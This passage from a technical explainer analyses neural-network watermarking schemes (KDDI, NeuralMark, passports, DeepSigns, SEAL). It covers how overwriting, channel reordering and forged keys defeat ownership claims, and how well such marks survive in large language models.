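
The attack did not noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. When it targeted the two larger layers, test error stayed between 7.35% and 7.96%, about the same as before.

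#### Why are larger layers safer?

The second key has 256 rows, so it controls 256 of the dimensions in which w can move, or 44% of them in the smallest layer. Writing the second mark resets this part of w, so the old projections shrink by about 44% on average. The new mark also disturbs the old projections at random, because the rows of the two keys aren't exactly orthogonal.

Suppose both marks have projections of 7.6 and the second training changes w as little as possible. In the smallest layer, the old projections shrink to about 4.2, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 7.6. That would flip 29% of the bits. The same calculation gives 9% for the middle layer and 0.8% for the largest. All three results are close to the measurements in the first row.

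It also explains why a second mark of 1,024 bits completely erases the first in the smallest layer. The second key then has more rows than w has numbers, so no direction is left in which the first mark could survive. An owner who expects overwriting should therefore choose a layer with a large M and leave much of its capacity unused.

#### An unreadable message can still be evidence

Li and colleagues conclude that the KDDI scheme is weak against overwriting, based on the large bit error rate after a 256-bit overwrite. They are right as far as the message is concerned. With 31% of the bits wrong, the capacity formula gives a limit of only about 28 bits of information, so an owner who had stored a long customer number there could not recover it.

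At an error rate of 0.309, the message is lost, but the mark can still be detected. Of the 256 bits, 79 are wrong and 177 are right. An unmarked network would match at least 177 bits only about once in 2.4 billion attempts, so an owner who had fixed the key and the bits beforehand could still show that the network descends from the marked one.

| Second mark | Layer | Bits still right | Chance for an unmarked network |
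|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | M = 576 | 177 | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 512 bits | M = 576 | 151 | 1 in 400 |
| 1,024 bits | M = 2,304 | 205 | 2 in 10²³ |
| 2,048 bits | M = 2,304 | 165 | 2 in a million |

Writing a new 512-bit mark over the original in the smallest layer is enough to leave too little evidence for a serious accusation. In the largest layer, fairly strong evidence remains even when the new mark is eight times as long as the original.

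Nagai and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which layer held the watermark. An attacker who didn't know could write a new watermark into every layer, but this would take much more computation. Nagai and colleagues still called overwriting a severe attack that needed a better defense.

#### Stronger attackers

In the 2018 test, the attacker embedded the second mark at an ordinary strength. Yao and colleagues raised the strength in 2025 by increasing λ, the weight of the embedding loss, for the second mark only. Their attacker knew the marked layer and trained the stolen ResNet-18 for 100 passes on a new dataset. At 1,000 times the original strength, with the network moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, these shares of the original bits were still right:

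| Scheme | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| KDDI, 2017 | 53.90% |
| GreedyMark | 49.60% |
| VoteMark | 59.37% |
| NeuralMark | 100% |

After this attack, 138 of the KDDI scheme's 256 bits still match. An unmarked network would match at least that many about 12% of the time, so the attack destroys both the message and the evidence of who made the model.

Some schemes can be overwritten only by a much stronger second mark. When the network moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, VoteMark kept 98.4% of its bits against a second mark of equal strength, 93.8% against one 100 times as strong, and 56.6% against one 1,000 times as strong. But an attacker has little reason to use a weaker mark. The network's accuracy stayed fairly stable as the strength rose, because training fits the network to its task and to the new mark at the same time.

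Larger training steps can remove the watermark, but they also damage the network. At a step size of 0.01, NeuralMark stayed above its 88.28% boundary on CIFAR-10, while the network lost 2.07 percentage points of accuracy. At 0.1 or more, the mark fell below the boundary, but the network performed too poorly to be worth stealing.

NeuralMark resists overwriting because each key selects its own small set of weights, so an attacker's mark mostly changes weights that the owner's mark doesn't use. This protection depends partly on the attacker using the same scheme. A second mark that used the whole layer would change the owner's weights too, so the 100% in the table doesn't guarantee that the owner's mark would survive every kind of overwriting.

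### Same function, different weights

An attacker can also make a mark unreadable without any training, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

Shuffling the filters or neurons of a hidden layer is one way to get from one such set to another, and rescaling them is a second. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and any positive number c,

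$$b\cdot\max(0,\,ax)=\frac{b}{c}\cdot\max(0,\,c\,ax)$$

so the incoming weight can double while the outgoing weight halves, and the rest of the network can't tell the difference.

The KDDI scheme averages over the marked layer's filters, so their order doesn't affect the watermark reading. The order of the layer's channels still affects it, and that order depends on the previous layer.

In the earlier example, w was (0.38, 0.27, 0.18, −0.46) after one training step, and the projections were 0.24 and 0.60, so both bits read as 1. Suppose each number belongs to its own channel and someone swaps the first and third channels. Then w becomes (0.18, 0.27, 0.38, −0.46), and the projections become −0.16 and 0.75. The first bit now reads as 0, although the network behaves exactly as before.

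The KDDI layer has 64 channels, and a random reordering leaves only one of them in place on average. About half the bits then come out wrong, as they would for an unmarked network. The reordering doesn't change the histogram of the weights, so an outsider could still notice that the layer is unusual, even though the owner could no longer read the mark.

Multiplying every number in w by the same positive factor keeps all the signs the same, so the bits don't change. Using different factors for different numbers changes the direction of w and can flip bits.

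Yan, Pan and colleagues built an attack on white-box watermarks from changes of this kind, which do not alter the network's function, in *And Then There Were None* (2022). They extended the idea to the network's structure in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), and report bit error rates above 50% with provably no loss of performance. The attacker needed no knowledge of the mark and very little computation.

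This confirms Nagai and colleagues' 2018 warning about changes of structure. The attacker also removes the watermark without harming the network, which undermines the usual argument that removing a good watermark must ruin the network.

#### Can the owner undo the change?

Reordering and rescaling only disguise the watermark, so a verifier who can restore the channels' original order and scale can recover every bit. Overwriting, however, destroys part of the watermark.

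One defence is therefore to put the suspect network into a standard form before reading the watermark. To standardise the scale, the verifier can divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length, as a vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. To restore the order, the owner can keep a copy of the original network and match each suspect neuron to the most similar one in the copy. This should work well if the attacker did nothing else, but heavy fine-tuning makes the neurons less similar to their originals and the matching less certain.

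The matching also creates a risk of false accusations. There are far more ways to order 64 channels than there are strings of 256 bits, so a claimant who could choose the order freely might find one that produces the right string from an unrelated network. Even an honest verifier can bias the result, because reordering the channels to make w look as much as possible like the owner's w will make some of the owner's bits appear in any network. It is safer to match the neurons by their weights in the previous layer, which doesn't carry the mark, and to run the same procedure on unrelated networks to see how often they match.

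The other defence is to store the mark in quantities that these changes leave alone. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is one example, because the factor c cancels out:

$$(ca)\cdot\frac{b}{c}=ab$$

Summing these products over all the neurons in a layer also removes the effect of the neurons' order. A mark in such sums would survive both kinds of change, and the verifier wouldn't need to match anything. But the owner has fewer independent numbers to write the mark in and has to coordinate the weights of two layers. Guo and colleagues build their watermark for language models on an invariant that combines several parts of the model.

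Structural changes are harder to undo than either of these. The altered network may have a different number of neurons, so the verifier first has to work out which parts of it correspond to the original.

### How do the schemes compare under attack?

Researchers usually test their own watermark against a few attacks that they choose themselves. *SoK*, the 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to test watermarks more thoroughly. It covers eleven schemes, including the KDDI watermark, DeepSigns and DeepMarks, and 29 attacks. Some of the attacks were already known, some were ordinary ways of deriving one model from another that nobody had tried against watermarks, and some were new.

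The methods fall into three groups:

- Input preprocessing alters the inputs before the network sees them, which can spoil the secret inputs of a black-box mark.
- Model modification changes the weights, as fine-tuning and pruning do.
- Model extraction trains a new network on the answers of the old one.

Lukas and colleagues treated each pairing of a watermark and an attack as a game in which the owner chooses the best settings for the watermark and the attacker chooses the best settings for the attack. An attack succeeded if it removed the watermark and the network stayed accurate. They also measured how long each attack took, since an attacker has little reason to run one that takes as long as training a new network. A scheme counted as robust only if the owner could find settings that withstood every attack.

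None of the eleven schemes passed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the networks remained accurate.

Part of this result was inevitable for a mark in the weights. Model extraction works like distillation, which leaves nothing of a KDDI watermark, so the scheme fails the *SoK* test even if nobody modifies the marked weights. The attacks that modify the model matter more to an owner who mainly worries about copied weights. The criticism of how researchers test their schemes applies either way, because several schemes failed against well-known methods that their designers had not tried.

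Later comparisons are narrower. In 2025, Yao and colleagues tested four schemes against forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, and their own, NeuralMark, did best overall. Their list of attacks doesn't include reordering or rescaling, although Yan and colleagues had published both of their studies by then. NeuralMark selects weights by their position in the layer, so after a reordering, a verifier would have to restore the original order before looking for the mark.

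## Can someone forge a claim to a model they did not train?

Under the original KDDI scheme, anyone who has a model's weights can produce a key and a bit string that match it perfectly, without changing the weights. A full match therefore counts as evidence only if the claimant had no chance to fit the key to the weights.

A forger leaves the owner's watermark intact and makes a rival claim to the model. This differs from fine-tuning, compression and overwriting, which Nagai and colleagues prepared for and which can damage the watermark. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) describes the resulting dispute. Alice trains a model, watermarks it and publishes it. Bob downloads it and works out a watermark of his own that fits the model. A verifier who checks both claims finds both watermarks.

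### How does Bob get his match?

In the worked example, the marked vector was w = (0.38, 0.27, 0.18, −0.46), and Alice reads 11 from it with her key. Bob can draw a random key and claim whatever bits he reads with it. If its rows are (0.5, −1.3, 0.8, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.4, −0.1, 1.6), the projections are −0.11 and −0.91, so he announces that his watermark is 00, and both bits match.

If Bob wants a particular string, say 10, he reverses the signs in the first row. Its projection becomes 0.11 and its bit becomes 1. The reversed row looks no more suspicious than the original, because a normal distribution centred on zero is equally likely to produce either.

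A projection of 0.11 is close to zero, and a verifier who looks at the unthresholded values might wonder why. But Bob can choose the projections too. To give row j any projection $t_j$ he likes, he adds the right multiple of w to it:

$$X'_j=X_j+\frac{t_j-X_j\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Multiplying this new row by w gives exactly $t_j$, so Bob can make a key to fit any string and any weights that are not all zero. In the main KDDI network, he could give every bit a projection of 7.6, like Alice's, by flipping the signs of some rows and then changing a typical row by about 2% of its length. He can also claim as many bits as he wants, because he can fit each row separately. Alice has to find one w that suits all her rows, which limits her to about twice as many bits as w has numbers.

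Fan and colleagues forged a key by freezing the weights of a marked network and training the key until it read a new 256-bit string from them. This took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, and required no training data. The entries of the forged key looked much like those of the real one. When they then fine-tuned the network for CIFAR-100 and, separately, for Caltech-101, both the real and forged watermarks still matched in full, so surviving fine-tuning doesn't help a verifier decide whose claim is true.

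Black-box marks have the same weakness. Fan and colleagues forged one in about 100 seconds by giving some pictures random labels and adding faint noise to the pictures until the network output those labels.

In 2025, Yao and colleagues tested forging against four schemes, using ResNet-18. The table gives the share of the forged bits that matched:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| KDDI, 2017 | 100% | 100% |
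| VoteMark | 100% | 100% |
| GreedyMark | 50.70% | 52.85% |
| NeuralMark | 48.56% | 49.41% |

The last two rows are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the attacks were not equally strong. For the KDDI scheme and VoteMark, the researchers trained a key to fit the weights. For GreedyMark and NeuralMark, they tried only ten random forgeries, because they considered reverse engineering impossible for one and infeasible for the other. The low figures confirm that random guessing fails, but the argument that a cleverer forger would also fail depends on the design of each scheme.

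### Fixing the key before the weights exist

One remedy is for Alice to prove that she chose her key and string before the weights existed. She then can't have fitted them to the weights, so a match on all 256 bits must come from embedding.

A claimant can use a commitment like the one *MeMark* requires to prove that she had her key and string by a certain date. She hashes the key, the string and a secret random number, and a trusted time-stamping service signs the hash together with the date. In a dispute, she reveals what she hashed, and the verifier checks that it produces the same hash.

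The hash should cover everything that affects the reading, including the choice of layer and the order of the numbers in w. If any of these choices is left open, a claimant can later try different options until one gives a match.

Alice is safest if she registers before training starts. Registering the day before release protects her against strangers, but not against an employee who copied the finished weights a week earlier. With the KDDI scheme, she can draw the key and string at random before training, so she loses nothing by registering them then.

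However, the time-stamp shows only when a key existed, not when someone embedded it. Bob could register a key in 2020, download Alice's model in 2026 and embed his old key in it. His registration would be genuine and older than hers. Alice can guard against this by also registering a hash of the finished weights before she releases them.

### How NeuralMark ties the string to the key

Instead of relying on dates, NeuralMark takes away the claimant's freedom to choose the string. The owner computes it from the key with SHAKE-256, a standard hash function whose output can have any length. The same string then determines which weights carry the mark. Embedding takes five steps:

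1. Draw a random key matrix X.
2. Hash X to get the watermark b, usually 256 bits long.
3. List the chosen layer's weights in order, write b repeatedly alongside them and keep only the weights next to a 1. Do the same to the remaining weights, for four rounds in all.
4. Average the surviving weights in groups (average pooling) to get the carrier vector.
5. Train the network with the KDDI embedding loss, so that X reads b from this vector.

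A layer of 36,864 weights would have about 2,304 left after the four rounds.

To verify a claim, the verifier hashes the claimant's key and checks that the result is b. The verifier then filters and pools the suspect model's weights and checks that enough of the resulting bits match b. The owner must store the key exactly, because changing one digit of one entry would produce a completely different hash.

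That sensitivity also stops Bob's method. With the KDDI scheme, he can adjust the key gradually until it fits his string, but with NeuralMark every adjustment gives him a new string and a new selection of weights, so he can't tell whether he is getting closer. Fan and colleagues argued that forging is always possible if the network's performance doesn't depend on the key. Their argument depends on a forger being able to search for a key efficiently, which a hash function prevents even though performance stays independent of the key.

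#### The 16-weight example

Yao and colleagues illustrate the filter with a layer of 16 weights and four-bit strings, 1010 for Alice and 0110 for Bob.

| | Weights Alice keeps | Weights Bob keeps | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All 16 | All 16 | 16 |
| After round 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| After round 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | None |

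In the second round, Alice applies 1010 to her eight remaining weights, which keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh. If she then pooled in pairs, she would average weight 1 with weight 5 and weight 9 with weight 13. She would read her four bits from those two averages, using a key with four rows of two entries.

The example slightly overstates the separation, because its two selections share no weights. For unrelated strings, the shared portion should roughly halve with each round, so after four rounds about 6% of Alice's selected weights would also be in Bob's selection. This small overlap is why NeuralMark resisted overwriting so well.

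#### Why must the string choose the weights?

Suppose a scheme hashed the key to get the string but let the owner choose freely which weights to read and keep that choice secret. Yao and colleagues show how Bob could forge a claim under this scheme. He uses a 256 × 256 identity matrix as his key. This matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each bit depends on a single weight. He hashes the matrix to get a string, then picks a positive weight from the layer for every 1 in the string and a negative weight for every 0. The hash is correct and all 256 bits match.

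In NeuralMark, Bob has no such choice, because his key fixes his string and his string fixes his weights.

### How safe is the forgery bound?

Yao and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that a forged key and T-bit string reach at least k matches. The limit is P(K ≥ k) from the coin-flip formula, which is the share of all T-bit strings that agree with a given string in at least k places. With 256 bits, the published paper requires 227 matches (88.29%), which puts the limit below 1 in 2¹²⁸. This requirement corrects a one-bit error in the preprint.

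The proof assumes that the hash function produces every string with equal probability. This is a standard idealisation, and nobody knows a practical way to exploit the difference between SHAKE-256 and this ideal. The proof also assumes that each bit of the forged string independently has a one-half probability of matching the bit read from the network. This assumption is less well justified, because in NeuralMark the forged string selects the weights and so influences the bits that the verifier reads.

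The four marked weights from earlier, (0.38, 0.27, 0.18, −0.46), show how this could go wrong. With two bits, one round of filtering and no pooling, the string 10 selects 0.38 and 0.18, and the string 01 selects 0.27 and −0.46. Bob chooses a key with the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), which uses only the second number in each pair. He reads 10 from the first pair and 01 from the second, so each string matches the weights it selects. The hash produces one of these two strings half the time, so Bob gets a full match half the time, although the formula allows one only a quarter of the time.

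This doesn't break the real scheme. A forger would need a similar key that works with 256 bits, four rounds and pooling, which scramble the relation between the string and the selected weights far more thoroughly. But the proof doesn't rule out such a key, and the test of ten random forgeries was not a search for one. The problem would not arise without the filter, because the bits read from the network would then depend only on the key, and the formula would be exact for an ideal hash. So hashing protects against forging, while the filter, which is meant to protect against overwriting, makes that protection harder to prove.

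#### Repeated tries

The limit applies to one attempt, and each further key Bob tries adds to his chance of success. If he tried a trillion keys every second for a year, his chance of reaching 227 matches would still be only about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹, assuming the formula holds.

If the verifier lowered the threshold to 166 matches, which occur by chance about once in 800,000 attempts, Bob could find a passing key on an ordinary computer. A verifier who relies on the hash alone must therefore keep the high threshold. A lower one is safe only if Alice also registered her key in advance.

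### Passports: making the network depend on the key

Fan and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which a network works properly only with the right key. They call the key a passport and use it in the network's normalisation layers. These layers multiply the signals in each channel by a scale factor γ and add a shift β, which an ordinary network learns in training and stores. A passport layer calculates them from the preceding convolutional layer's weights W and two secret inputs, $P_\gamma$ and $P_\beta$:

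$$\gamma=\mathrm{Avg}(W*P_\gamma),\qquad \beta=\mathrm{Avg}(W*P_\beta)$$

The star stands for convolution, the same sliding operation the layer applies to its normal inputs, and Avg averages the result in each channel. A wrong passport gives wrong scales and shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with counterfeit passports fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

The passport can also carry a message in the signs of the scale factors, one bit per channel. For this, the owner writes each bit $b_i$ as +1 or −1 and adds another term to the training loss:

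$$\sum_i \max(0.1-\gamma_i b_i,\;0)$$

The term is zero once every scale factor has the right sign and a size of at least 0.1. The verifier then checks that the signs encode the owner's string and that the network performs well with the passport in place.

Fan and colleagues propose three ways to use passports. In the first, the owner gives every customer the passport with the model, but running the network then takes about 10% more computation, and every customer has to keep the passport safe. In the second, the owner trains the network to work with both ordinary normalisation and passport layers, releases the ordinary version, and adds the passport layers only during a dispute. The third adds a black-box mark to the second, so that the owner can check a suspect model through its answers before asking for its weights.

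#### Later attacks on passports

The defence works only if nobody can find a second passport that works. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, used a small part of the training data to find substitutes. They replaced the passport layers with ordinary normalisation layers and trained new scale factors and shifts.

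Simple training tends to leave the scale factors with their original signs, which would reproduce Alice's string. Chen and colleagues therefore passed all of a layer's scale factors through a small two-layer neural network, which made it easier for them to cross zero. They used 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures:

| Network | Passport layers | Accuracy, real passport | Accuracy, substitute | Bits that differ |
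|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30% | 92.87% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.8% |

In a separate test, the attackers used 10,000 pictures that the owner had not trained on, and accuracy fell by only about one point. The attack was less successful on Caltech-256, where the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers fell from 55.43% to 47.85%. A strict verifier might reject Bob's passport for that drop, but a loss of one or two points on CIFAR-10 would be weak grounds for rejecting it.

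Under Fan and colleagues' approach, a forger needs some training data and a training run instead of a minute's computation. This makes forgery harder but does not rule it out for a determined rival. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the positions of the passport layers or tying the passport to the signals inside the network instead of the weights. According to Yao and colleagues, another group has since used a hash to link passports to their watermarks, because it found that making the model's performance depend on the passport was not enough.

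### Greedy selection: a mark without a key

A forger can fit a key to the weights only if the watermarking scheme uses a key. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021) describes a scheme that doesn't. The method, which Yao and colleagues call GreedyMark, picks out a few important weights by a fixed rule and embeds the mark in values computed from them. The verifier applies the same rule to the suspect model and needs no secret data from the claimant.

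Every model then has only one reading, and Bob can't change it without changing the weights. A string he makes up will match about half the bits, as in the 2025 test. But Bob can read Alice's string as easily as the verifier can, and could announce it as his own. So the string itself has to identify Alice. It could be her digital signature on a statement about the model, since anyone can check the signature but only she can produce it.

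The weak point is overwriting, because Bob can also find the important weights. In a test by Yao and colleagues, adding a second mark no stronger than the first reduced the original to 48.8% matching bits. Chen and colleagues also replaced a greedy mark with a new string that matched in full, while accuracy on Caltech-256 fell only from 54.98% to 54.37%. They retrained the marked weights and added a small network after them, so they overwrote the mark rather than forging a claim to an unchanged model.

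### Who wins when two people claim the same model?

If Bob adds his mark to Alice's model without removing hers, his copy contains both marks. Yao and colleagues argue that a trusted third party can still identify Alice as the owner, because only she can submit a copy without the other's mark.

The rule fails with the original KDDI scheme and can even pick the wrong person. Suppose Bob swaps the first and third channels of Alice's four-number network, as in the earlier reordering example. Then w becomes (0.18, 0.27, 0.38, −0.46), and Alice's key reads 01 instead of 11. Bob then chooses a key with the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which depend only on the numbers that stayed in place.

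| | Alice's copy | Bob's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's key, expecting 11 | 11 | 01 |
| Bob's key, expecting 10 | 10 | 10 |

Bob's mark is in both copies, and Alice's is intact only in her own, so Bob is the owner under the rule. He can do the same at full size without training anything, because each row of his key has 576 entries and has to meet only two conditions, one for each copy.

The rule therefore works only if the scheme prevents forging, through registration or a hash, so that Bob's mark can't appear in Alice's copy unless he embedded it there. Bob must also be unable to remove or disguise Alice's mark. If he overwrites a KDDI mark strongly enough, or shuffles the channels and the verifier doesn't restore their order, Alice and Bob can each show a copy that seems to contain only their own mark, and the rule can't settle who made the model.

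Alice must have kept a clean copy of her model, and the verifier must check that the two submitted copies are versions of the same network. Otherwise Bob could submit a different network that he trained and marked himself, and call it the original. Yao and colleagues think he would have to train a new model to do this, at great expense, but a rival company may already have one.

A dated hash of the finished weights would often be a simpler way to resolve such a dispute. If Alice registered the hash before release and Bob can't produce any version from before that date, her copy came first, regardless of what watermarks later copies contain.

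#### What if Alice never marked her model?

Suppose Alice publishes an unmarked model. Bob draws a key, registers it, fine-tunes the model to embed his mark and releases the result as his own work. His mark is technically genuine, since the hash is correct, the key is older than the marked copy and every bit matches. Bob can show a copy with only his mark, and Alice has no mark to show, so he counts as the owner under the two-claimants rule.

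Alice can still point to her own release. If it is older than Bob's and doesn't contain his mark, he must have added the mark later. Bob might reply that she obtained an early version of his model from before he marked it, and she can't disprove that with a watermark. The verifier would then need evidence about the training itself, such as the records Upstage opened in the Korean dispute.

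## Do these schemes work for large language models?

These schemes partly work for large language models. Researchers have embedded marks in language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and read nearly every bit after fine-tuning and quantisation. But their merging and distillation tests are much easier than the names suggest, and some of the marks make the model noticeably worse.

A large language model has plenty of weights to hold a watermark, but the key can become very large. One square weight matrix in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A random key for a 256-bit watermark, with a row for each bit and a column for each of those weights, would have 4.3 billion entries, more than half the number of weights in the whole model. Owners therefore generate the key from a seed, mark only some of the weights, or read the bits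 from a shorter vector.

A bigger change is that owners usually mark a language model after training it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* points out that people routinely fine-tune, quantise and merge open models after release. Most of the schemes described so far were developed on image classifiers that few people ever modified, although Yao and colleagues did try NeuralMark on GPT-2, an early language model.

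### Reading activations instead of weights

Several newer schemes read their bits from activations, the numbers a layer produces while the network processes an input. The reason is that activations for familiar inputs may stay roughly the same even when fine-tuning changes many weights.

The idea dates to 2018, when *DeepSigns*, by Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, applied it to image classifiers. It kept the KDDI reading rule but used a layer's mean activations as the carrier. For pictures of one class, the layer's activations cluster around a mean, a list of M numbers, one for each neuron. The owner picks one or more classes and a secret set of training pictures from them, then shifts the means until they encode the watermark. For CIFAR-10, the secret set has about 500 pictures, or 1% of the training data.

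To read the mark, the verifier averages a layer's activations over the secret pictures in each class, then multiplies each average by a random key matrix. Suppose the layer has four neurons, and two secret pictures from the same class produce (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Their mean is (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). With the two key rows from the first worked example, the projections are 0.22 and −0.01, so the bits are 1 and 0.

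The owner embeds the bits by fine-tuning with two extra loss terms:

$$E=E_0+\lambda_1\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\|\mu_i-f_i(x)\|^2-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C},\,j\notin\mathcal{C}}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2\Big)+\lambda_2E_R$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of chosen classes, $\mu_i$ is the mean for class i and $f_i(x)$ is the layer's activation for one picture of that class. The first new term pulls each chosen cluster together and pushes it away from the others, so that its mean stays well defined. The second applies the KDDI embedding loss to the means. Rouhani and colleagues set both λs to 0.01.

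| Host network | Bits | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 4 | 98.54% | 98.13% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.47% | 80.70% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% |

All three marks were read without errors after 200 more passes of training, and also after an attacker who knew which layer held the mark embedded a second one there. This is weak evidence for the first two networks, because an unmarked network would match their four-bit marks by chance once in 16 attempts, but it is much more convincing for the network with the 128-bit mark.

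Activations limit the payload just as weights do, although Rouhani and colleagues also argued that only weights limit it. Their reading rule has the same limit of about 2M bits for each mean, so an owner can embed more only by using several classes. They embedded at most 128 bits, while the KDDI scheme had already embedded thousands.

#### What has to stay secret?

With a KDDI mark, the owner keeps the key matrix, the bit string and the choice of layer secret. With DeepSigns, the owner also keeps the pictures and their classes secret. Anyone with the weights can average a layer's filters, but an outsider who guesses the right layer still can't compute the carrier.

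The extra secret also means that the owner has to store the pictures for as long as the mark is needed, the verifier has to run the network, and a court case may expose private training data.

Shuffling the neurons in the layer before the marked one scrambles a KDDI mark but does not affect a DeepSigns mark, because the marked layer still produces the same activations. Shuffling the marked layer's own neurons scrambles the DeepSigns mark and leaves the KDDI mark intact.

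Rouhani and colleagues describe collecting activations from a remote service, but an ordinary service returns only answers, so reading the mark in the hidden layer requires white-box access. For remote checks, DeepSigns has a separate zero-bit mark, made of 20 random pictures with prearranged labels.

### SEAL: hiding bits in known facts

*SEAL*, from November 2025, applies activation reading to facts that a language model has already learned. A language model processes text as tokens, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. This list typically has about 4,000 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters. SEAL stores each bit in the hidden state for the subject of one fact.

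1. The owner picks one fact for each bit, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The model must already give the right answer with a probability above about 0.9. These facts are the anchors.
2. The owner assigns each anchor a random bit and draws two secret vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, $v_0$ for a 0 and $v_1$ for a 1.
3. For each anchor, an optimiser looks for a small shift δ in the hidden state of the subject's last token. The shifted state should point towards the vector for the assigned bit and away from every other secret vector, and the model should still answer "France".
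4. The owner edits the weights so that the model produces these shifts by itself.

The fourth step borrows a technique called model editing, which other researchers developed to change single facts in a model. It needs no gradient training, because a formula gives the change to the weight matrix directly:

$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_i\delta_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(C+\sum_ik_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $k_i$ is the edited matrix's input for anchor i, and C summarises the matrix's inputs for ordinary text. The change maps each $k_i$ to roughly the shift $\delta_i$, and including C limits the effect on other inputs. The owner can also spread the edit over several layers.

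To read a bit, the verifier feeds in the anchor, takes the subject's hidden state h and computes its cosine similarity with $v_0$ and $v_1$. The larger one gives the bit. Since both vectors have length 1, this is the same as asking whether

$$h\cdot(v_1-v_0)>0$$

which is the 2017 reading rule with $v_1-v_0$ as the key row. The difference is that each bit now has its own carrier instead of sharing one w.

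*SEAL* argues that an attacker who wants to keep the model's knowledge must also keep the mark, because the mark is part of how the model recalls facts. This claim is too strong, because the model answered "France" just as well before the owner shifted anything, so its knowledge of that fact doesn't depend on the mark. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning leaves the shift in place.

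#### Reading without the weights

SEAL also has a black-box variant. Before release, the owner shifts the hidden states of some other facts slightly along each secret vector and records which output tokens' scores change most. These changes are the vector's signature. Later, the owner queries the suspect service for its scores on those tokens when it processes the anchors, and checks which signature fits better.

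Fine-tuning changes the scores for reasons unrelated to the mark. To correct for this, the owner compares the suspect model's scores on the reference facts with those of the original marked model, estimates the average drift and adjusts the signatures. In a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, this correction reduced the errors in the 64-bit mark from ten to one.

The error rate depends heavily on which layer holds the mark. With the mark only in layer 5, 36% of the bits were wrong even before anyone altered the model, while layer 30, close to the output, gave no errors. The owner also needs a service that reveals token scores. *SEAL* treats such access as normal, but *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an auditor gets only text.

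#### What did the tests show?

The tests covered six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. These are the highest white-box error rates for payloads of 64 to 512 bits:

| Test | What happened to the marked model | Highest BER |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | More training on instructions, by default in layers 5 to 10 | 0.52% |
| LoRA | Training of small add-on matrices, with the original weights frozen | 0.63% |
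| Quantisation | Rounding of the weights to 8 bits | 0.36% |
| Merging | Mixing with a fine-tuned copy of itself, in shares of 70% and 30% | 0.95% |
| Distillation | Training to imitate a larger model | 0.12% |

The first three results are good. In a harder test, an attacker fine-tuned exactly the layers that held the mark. A verifier with access to the weights still read every bit correctly, and one with only black-box access misread at most 2 of the 64 bits.

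The merging result is much weaker evidence, because both of the merged models contained the watermark. Merging a stolen model with an unrelated one would dilute the mark, and SEAL's test doesn't measure this. The distillation test has a similar flaw, because the marked model was the student and so began with the mark in its weights. If a rival instead trains a fresh network on a marked model's answers, that network starts without the mark, and nothing in the test suggests that it would acquire one.

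The effect on performance also looks larger than *SEAL* claims. The paper reports an average difference of 0.022 over 15 language tests with a 64-bit mark and 0.058 with a 512-bit mark, and calls both negligible. These figures appear to be fractions of all answers rather than percentages. On COPA, which researchers usually score on 100 questions, the difference with 64 bits is exactly 0.010 for all three models, which fits one changed answer per model. If the figures are fractions, a 64-bit mark changes the average test score by about 2 percentage points and a 512-bit mark by nearly 6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the differences are 4.5 and 9.7 points. The paper doesn't separate gains from losses, so some of these changes may be improvements.

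SEAL's acceptance rule is stricter than it needs to be. It counts a claim as proven only if every bit matches, but three of five fine-tuned models had one wrong bit in 64 when read through their token scores, even after the drift correction. An unmarked model would match at least 63 of 64 random bits by chance only about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so the owner could safely allow one error.

Embedding 64 bits takes about five minutes. Forging a watermark is as easy as with the KDDI scheme, because Bob can run his own facts through the model and swap $v_0$ and $v_1$ wherever the bit is wrong. The owner therefore has to register the anchors, vectors and bits before releasing the model.

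### Functional Subspace Watermarking

SEAL chooses its secret vectors at random. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (March 2026) first looks for directions in the hidden state that the model relies on and that compression barely changes. A mark in these directions should be hard to remove without harming the model.

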